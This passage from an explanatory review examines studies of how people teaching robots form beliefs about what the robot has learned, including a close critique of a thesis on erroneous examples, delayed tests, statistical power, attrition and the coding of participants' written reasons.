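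The tests with real people are more convincing because researchers asked participants directly about their beliefs. In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned, then rated from 1 to 5 how well it had learned each of three preferences. They gave lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about. A later in-person experiment with ten participants compared combined questions with purely informative ones. The robot was learning which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it, but the researchers had secretly prevented it from learning about the cup. After twelve combined questions, participants recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not the cup. After twelve purely informative questions, their ratings were near the middle of the scale for all three.

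Habibian and colleagues describe the second group of answers as misled. Ratings near the middle suggest people were unsure rather than confidently wrong. Even so, they had failed to notice two things the robot had learned and one it hadn't.

### Deciding when to stop

A teacher's decision to stop can also reveal what they believe. In another task, Habibian and colleagues let the same ten people end the lesson whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone. They counted the robot as ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which usually took two to four questions. With the combined questions, people typically stopped after about six. With the informative ones, nobody stopped before the limit of twelve. Here the robot's regret helps to measure the person, because researchers can compare it with the decision to stop. The measure also depends on how cautious people are, since someone who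 believes the robot is probably ready may ask for two more questions to be safe.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) reduced this problem by paying the largest bonus to people who stopped as soon as the learner was ready. It analysed results from 30 people who taught card-sorting rules to a virtual learner. Trying to stop too early suggests that the teacher overestimates the learner, while showing more cards after it has learned the rule suggests that the teacher underestimates it. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher believed about it. When it detected a likely mistake, it named the idea the teacher seemed to be teaching and an alternative it had not yet ruled out.

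People chose more informative cards for this learner than for two simpler versions. They also made fewer early attempts to stop, but that drop could be due to chance. They did not place significantly fewer extra cards, and they were not significantly more confident that they understood what the learner knew. The statements improved the teaching, but there is no clear evidence that they improved the teachers' beliefs.

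Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to build the teacher's thinking into a score. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot the concepts behind a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time, and typed what they meant to teach. The score was

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned / concepts learned)

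Suppose someone intends to teach "different colours" and "different shapes", but the robot learns only the first. The researchers give this example a mismatch of 0.5, but their formula gives zero, because the robot learned nothing that the person hadn't intended. The formula compares what the person meant to teach with what the robot learned, and leaves out what the person believes afterwards. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot also learned about shapes could therefore get a perfect score.

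People who received feedback based on this score taught the robot 10.5 of 13 concepts on average. Those told only whether it had learned something taught it 9.5, a difference that was barely significant in a one-sided test. Yet the first group agreed slightly less strongly that they had a correct idea of how the robot learns (2.06 against 2.24 out of 5).

### Statements that update the teacher

A teacher's idea of what the robot has learned can also go out of date when someone else teaches it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studied this with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants took turns with a simulated second teacher whose examples they couldn't see. In some lessons, the robot opened each of the participant's rounds with an understanding statement.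 It displayed two table settings and marked the one it had learned to prefer, which might show that the cup belongs to the right of the plate.

In one kind of lesson, statements summarised what the robot had learned. In another, they addressed whatever the teacher was most likely to be wrong about. The researchers call these ToM-2 statements, after second-order theory of mind, which means reasoning about what someone else thinks you know. A third kind of lesson had no statements.

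Mirenzi and Admoni report two scores, both for the robot. The first is belief alignment:

alignment = the average of w · w*, over the weights w that the robot considers possible

Here w* is the list of correct weights, and all the lists have unit length. Alignment is 1 if the robot is certain of the correct weights, and lower if it is wrong or unsure. The second score is the drop in regret, added up over the participant's own rounds to exclude the other teacher's work.

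| ToM-2 statements compared with | Gain in final alignment | Gain in regret drop |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0.30 (p = .006) | 0.24 (p = .038) |
| Summary statements | 0.24 (p = .018) | 0.07 (p = .476) |

The gains are small, and they are measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's own lessons. If those differences follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.30 means that about 62% of people would leave the robot better aligned when they had ToM-2 statements than when they had none. The lessons participants themselves taught were not clearly better with the targeted statements than with the summaries.

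Mirenzi and Admoni collected two direct measures of people's beliefs but do not report the results of either. After each turn, participants rated how much the robot had learned about each object's location. They also had to restate each understanding statement by completing a sentence that began "The robot believes", and comparing their sentences with the statements would show whether they had understood them. Mirenzi and Admoni showed that the statements correct a teacher's picture of the robot only in simulations, where the teacher was a program whose error they could calculate. The statements probably had a similar effect on people, but the alignment and regret scores can't confirm it.

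### Naming the feature that the robot is missing

People who demonstrate a task may forget to show something that matters to them. Someone carrying a mug across a table might keep it upright every time but pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed software that looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names them as uncertain and asks for new demonstrations.

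The researchers tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. Participants knew that the mug should stay upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and from people. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot offered no guidance, performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure that it always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation and not the software's ability to identify that feature.

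To measure how well the robot recovered the true reward, the researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones, used software to learn a reward function from them, and scored the paths it favoured under the true objective. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the score rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own performance.

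Most of this advantage came from how the software handled the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed that people had concentrated on the named feature and gave their demonstrations more influence over that feature's weight. Without this adjustment, the score fell by 0.017 after explanations too. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three groups of demonstrations, the groups no longer differed significantly. The reward score is therefore weak evidence that people's demonstrations were better after an explanation, although an explanation gives the software a good reason to make the adjustment.

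Merker and colleagues also measured people's workload, which did not differ significantly between methods, and asked which method they preferred. Five chose the explanation, five chose watching the robot perform, and two chose no guidance. The closest test of belief was a question about which features people had emphasised. Because the instructions had told them to focus on what the robot didn't understand, their answers suggest what they thought it was missing. After watching the robot perform, they often emphasised the wrong feature. After an explanation, nearly everyone emphasised the right one, but they could do so by repeating what the robot had just told them.

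People also couldn't tell from the feature's name what the robot had got wrong about it. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the mug as far away as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before.

### Asking the teacher to predict the robot

None of these experiments asked the teachers to predict what the robot would do with the objective it had learned so far. Researchers could do this with the ordinary prediction test, scored by the robot's current weights instead of the correct ones:

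regret = R_learned(robot's route) − R_learned(route the person predicts)

The researchers would need to choose the grids carefully, because a teacher who hasn't noticed any mistakes will probably predict the route they want. On Ben's grid, where the detour takes four extra steps, Carla's objective and the robot's faulty version both lead straight through the mud, so she would be right even if she thought the robot had learned everything. On Ana's grid, the two objectives lead to different routes. If Carla predicts the detour, her regret is one step, and the researchers know she has missed the robot's mistake. If she predicts the robot will drive through the mud, her regret is zero, although the robot's own regret is still one step.

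## Delayed tests and written reasons: whether understanding lasts

In the prediction experiments described so far, people drew their test routes soon after the teaching ended. But someone who shares a building with a delivery robot also has to predict what it will do the next morning, and may have forgotten by then how strongly it avoids mud. The Carnegie Mellon group's tests also recorded only the routes, so the researchers had to guess most of the reasoning behind them. Rithika Narayan addressed both problems in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis finished in May 2025 and posted online in August 2026. Narayan tested people twice, about a day apart, and asked two of the three groups to write down their reasons during practice.

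### What an immediate test can miss

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do during or just after a lesson, from learning, which is what they retain. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews experiments in which the two conflict. In one from 1978, people either studied material repeatedly or repeatedly tried to recall it. Five minutes later, those who had kept studying recalled 50% and those who had practised recalling it only 28%. After two days, the figures were 23% and 25%. A single test at five minutes would have shown only the advantage of repeated study, which disappeared within two days.

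According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, an analysis of many such experiments found that practice tests beat restudying by 0.41 standard deviations when the final test came within a day, and by 0.69 when it came later. Lee's comparison of the open and full feedback loops used an immediate test, so it may have understated the benefit of practice tests. This is uncertain because recalling a text differs from planning a route on a new grid.

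Narayan had a more specific reason to expect a delayed benefit. An erroneous example is a wrong solution in which learners have to find and correct the mistakes. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, 390 school pupils learned about decimals either by correcting such examples or by solving the same problems themselves. The groups did equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the pupils who had corrected errors scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. The experiment repeated a smaller one by Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014), reported in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, where the pupils who corrected errors also did better on the delayed test but liked the lessons less.

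Erroneous examples don't always help. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no benefit from adding them to an online fractions tutor for undergraduates.

### Three kinds of practice

Narayan recruited 39 people online, aged 21 to 77, and taught them about both the delivery robot and the skateboard robot. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and practice grids, taken from Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment, and was shown the best route after a mistake. The groups differed in what they did on the practice grids.

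- **Control (14 people).** They drew the route that they expected the robot to take.
- **Self-explanation (13 people).** They drew the route and typed their reasons.
- **Erroneous examples (12 people).** They saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, drew the correct one and explained that too.

To find convincing wrong routes, Narayan went back to the routes Lee's participants had drawn. If more than half of the wrong answers on a grid were the same route, Narayan used that one. On other grids, Narayan looked for different routes that earned the same reward and could have come from the same false belief. On one delivery grid, most of the people who made a mistake cut through the mud in one of two ways, and both routes suggested that they, like Ana, thought mud was less bad than two steps.

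This design gives the erroneous-example group extra information as well as more to think about. Before drawing anything, someone who sees Ana's route and knows it is wrong can conclude that mud is worse than two steps. If the group had predicted better, researchers couldn't have told whether analysing the mistake had helped or whether people had benefited from a strong hint.

After the teaching, everyone predicted the robots' routes on new grids. Thirty people came back 24 to 36 hours later and did so again.

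### No reliable difference on either day

Narayan expected the erroneous-example group to draw the most optimal routes, have the lowest regret and decline the least between the tests, and the control group to do worst on all three. The results did not reliably support any of these predictions. The table gives the p-values for the comparisons between groups.

| Score | Immediate test | Delayed test | Change between tests |
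|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal responses | p = .53 | p = .87 | p = .59 |
| Regret | p = .70 | p = .93 | p = .23 |

The groups' improvement ratings did not differ significantly either (p = .25), nor did their agreement that the learning was "taxing" (p = .35), even though two of the groups had more work to do. Narayan suggests that people may have judged how hard the strategy was and ignored the typing. Some people also wrote very short or nonsensical reasons. If many did so, the experiment was a weak test of whether explaining helps. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had a similar problem and excluded explanations that were gibberish or shorter than three words.

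The averages moved in the direction Narayan had hoped. Both groups that gave reasons drew optimal routes slightly more often on the second day than on the first, while the control group drew them less often. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group and rose in the control group. The thesis's abstract describes this as improved retention, but the tests in the last column of the table do not support such a firm claim.

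Scores also went up overnight, though nobody had taught the participants anything more about the robots, so "retention" is an odd word for the result. They may have learned something by taking the first test. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, which used a similar two-test design, raises the possibility that an immediate test strengthens what people have learned. In Narayan's study, everyone took the first test, which could have helped the control group remember more. Researchers could avoid this by giving half of each group only the delayed test.

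A one-day delay may also be too short. The pupils who learned about decimals waited a week, and Narayan notes that education researchers have no standard interval. The right delay depends on the user, because a surgeon needs to remember a medical robot's behaviour for longer than a pedestrian needs to remember a delivery robot's. An early advantage can fade. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tried to correct 375 people's misconceptions about psychology. A personalised conversation with an AI system worked better than a textbook passage at first and after ten days, but not after two months.

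Robotics researchers have tried longer delays when teaching people skills. *CANINE* (2026), which describes a robot guide dog that coaches its visually impaired users, includes a follow-up after two weeks with only five people. For *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), researchers invited 20 people back after about two months to see whether training had made them better at demonstrating tasks to a robot. Neither follow-up tested whether people remembered a robot's objective.

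### Small groups and missing people

Narayan's results are also compatible with a real benefit that the study was too small to detect. On the second day, the erroneous-example group had ten people and the control group had twelve. With groups this small, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. If correcting wrong routes helped people as much as correcting decimals helped the pupils, a direct comparison of the two groups would detect the benefit only about one time in nine.

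Narayan estimates that a larger study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Even with 40 per group, a study would detect an effect of 0.33 standard deviations only about three times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 145 people per group.

Uneven dropout is a further problem. The self-explanation group lost 5 of its 13 members (38%), while the control group lost 2 of 14 (14%) and the erroneous-example group lost 2 of 12 (17%). With such small groups the difference could be chance, but typing reasons repeatedly may also have put people off. If less patient people left the self-explanation group but stayed in the control group, random assignment no longer makes the two comparable.

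The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that grades education research, treats such imbalances as a serious source of bias. The charts of acceptable loss in its *WWC Standards Brief for Attrition* stop at a gap of 11 percentage points between groups, and the gap here is 24. The group with the most encouraging change in regret also lost the most people. Only eight remained, so one person who recovered from a bad first test could account for much of the change.

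### Degrees of freedom that do not fit three groups

Narayan reports F(1,39) = 0.65, p = .528 for the comparison of optimal responses on the immediate test. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which count the independent pieces of information behind each kind of variation. For 39 people in three groups, they should be 3 − 1 = 2 and 39 − 3 = 36. A first number of 1 would be right for two groups.

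A reader can check which part is wrong. When the first number is 2 and the second is d, the p-value is

p = (1 + 2F/d)^(−d/2)

With F = 0.65 and d = 36, this gives p = .528, as reported. Degrees of freedom of 1 and 39 would have given about .43. The other comparisons between groups also fit, using d = 27 for the 30 people who returned. Narayan therefore seems to have analysed three groups correctly but printed the wrong degrees of freedom, an error that doesn't affect the conclusions.

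### Sorting 363 written reasons

The written reasons are probably the study's most useful contribution. Lee had only 47 comments, from people who chose to answer an open question. Narayan collected 363 explanations from the 25 people in the two groups that had to give reasons, and two coders sorted them into five types.

| Type | What the person writes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | What features cost or earn, and whether they are worth it | A charging station is too far out of the way to be worth visiting |
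| Imitation | Earlier demonstrations or tests | "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously" |
| Procedural | The task or goal, without saying how to save points | "Dropping off the circle at the grey square" |
| Understanding | How confused or confident they feel | |
| Other | Anything else | |

Each coder sorted 220 explanations, and 72 of these were the same for both. (That makes 368 explanations instead of 363, a small discrepancy that the thesis leaves unexplained.) They agreed on 78% of the shared ones, so they disagreed on about 16. Some agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

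κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.63 implies that two coders would agree about 41% of the time by chance. This figure is high because one type was much more common than the rest, so coders who both chose it often would frequently agree without reading closely.

These figures are respectable but borderline. The What Works Clearinghouse's handbook sets minimums of 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.60, based on at least 20% of the judgements. Narayan's coders meet the minimum for kappa and narrowly miss the other two. Other researchers who sorted people's comments about AI agents report similar agreement, for example 75.6% in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

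Most of the explanations were about costs and rewards, which Narayan takes as support for the assumption that people learn a robot's objective by something like inverse reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than Lee's comments, but the erroneous-example group had to explain why a route was wrong, which is hard to do without mentioning costs. The control group wrote nothing, so its members may have reasoned differently.

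The categories also describe how people reasoned, not whether they were right. Ana could write that she drove through the mud because going round would waste two steps, and the coders would count this as reasoning about costs even though she has the trade-off backwards. Measuring what people have understood also requires categories for specific facts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) recorded whether participants noticed particular things about a game-playing agent, including a flaw in its estimates that the paper called paranoia. Only eight participants pointed out this flaw, and all eight had seen the agent's rewards.

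Written reasons can also help distinguish a false belief about the objective from a planning mistake, which regret can't do. A participant who needlessly fetches the skateboard might write "riding earns points", for example, or only "the skateboard is close". One of Narayan's participants wrote that they were "testing my theory of green's value", so they may have drawn a route to see how the software would respond, without believing it was the best one. Software that adapts to mistakes, as the full feedback loop does, would treat such an experiment as a false belief and start to correct it.

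### People who wrote about costs predicted better

Narayan then labelled each of the 25 people by the type of reason they gave most often. Fifteen mostly wrote about costs and rewards, four about the procedure, three about their own understanding, two about earlier examples, and one was labelled "other". The 15 tended to have lower regret and draw more optimal routes than the rest on both days, though the person labelled "other" did about as well and sometimes better. The other groups had only one to four people each, so this pattern in the averages is weak evidence.

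Even with more participants, the pattern wouldn't show that thinking about costs improves predictions, because Narayan did not assign people to a way of reasoning. Narayan notes that people who naturally think this way may also be better at the task. For example, a patient participant may both count steps carefully on the test grids and write fuller reasons.

People's understanding could also have influenced the reasons they wrote. They wrote their reasons after watching demonstrations, so those who had already worked out the trade-off could write about costs, while those who were lost could only restate the goal or say they were confused. The "understanding" category includes statements of confusion, and it would be surprising if people who mostly wrote those had predicted well.

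If giving reasons made people think about costs, and thinking about costs lowered regret, the two groups that gave reasons should have had lower regret than the control group. Their regret was not reliably lower, though the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A better test would advise a randomly chosen group to compare the costs of two routes before each practice prediction, then measure everyone's regret on grids where nobody receives that advice.

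### Tests that confirm what people already believe

While piloting the study, Narayan noticed that people often rated a practice test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. An ideal learner would usually do the opposite. The information in an event, measured in bits, is −log₂ of its probability. Someone who is 90% sure of a route gains 0.15 bits from learning that it is right, but 3.3 bits from learning that it is wrong.

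People who give high ratings after a correct answer may be right to do so, though. Someone who was only 50% sure gains one bit of information whether the answer turns out to be right or wrong. People who learn they were right can also stop looking for another theory, while those who are corrected may not know why they were wrong.

Memory researchers have seen a similar reaction to mistakes. *The benefits of impossible tests* describes an experiment in which people expected to remember word pairs less well if they had to guess the answer first, even though guessing improved their memory. It also describes a survey in which 91% of students thought it at least moderately important to avoid errors while studying, yet 96% found feedback on errors at least moderately helpful.

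Narayan suggests that the wrong routes contradicted people's beliefs and confused them, which made them feel they understood less. This could explain why the erroneous-example group did not give the highest improvement ratings, as Narayan had predicted. But Narayan reports no numbers for the pilot observation, and the main study did not test it.

Researchers could use existing data from Narayan's study and the 2024 experiment to check whether each person's improvement ratings are higher after right practice routes than after wrong ones. If they are, a group's average rating partly measures how often its members were already right, and a teacher who chose practice tests by their ratings would end up with tests that people could pass before the lesson.
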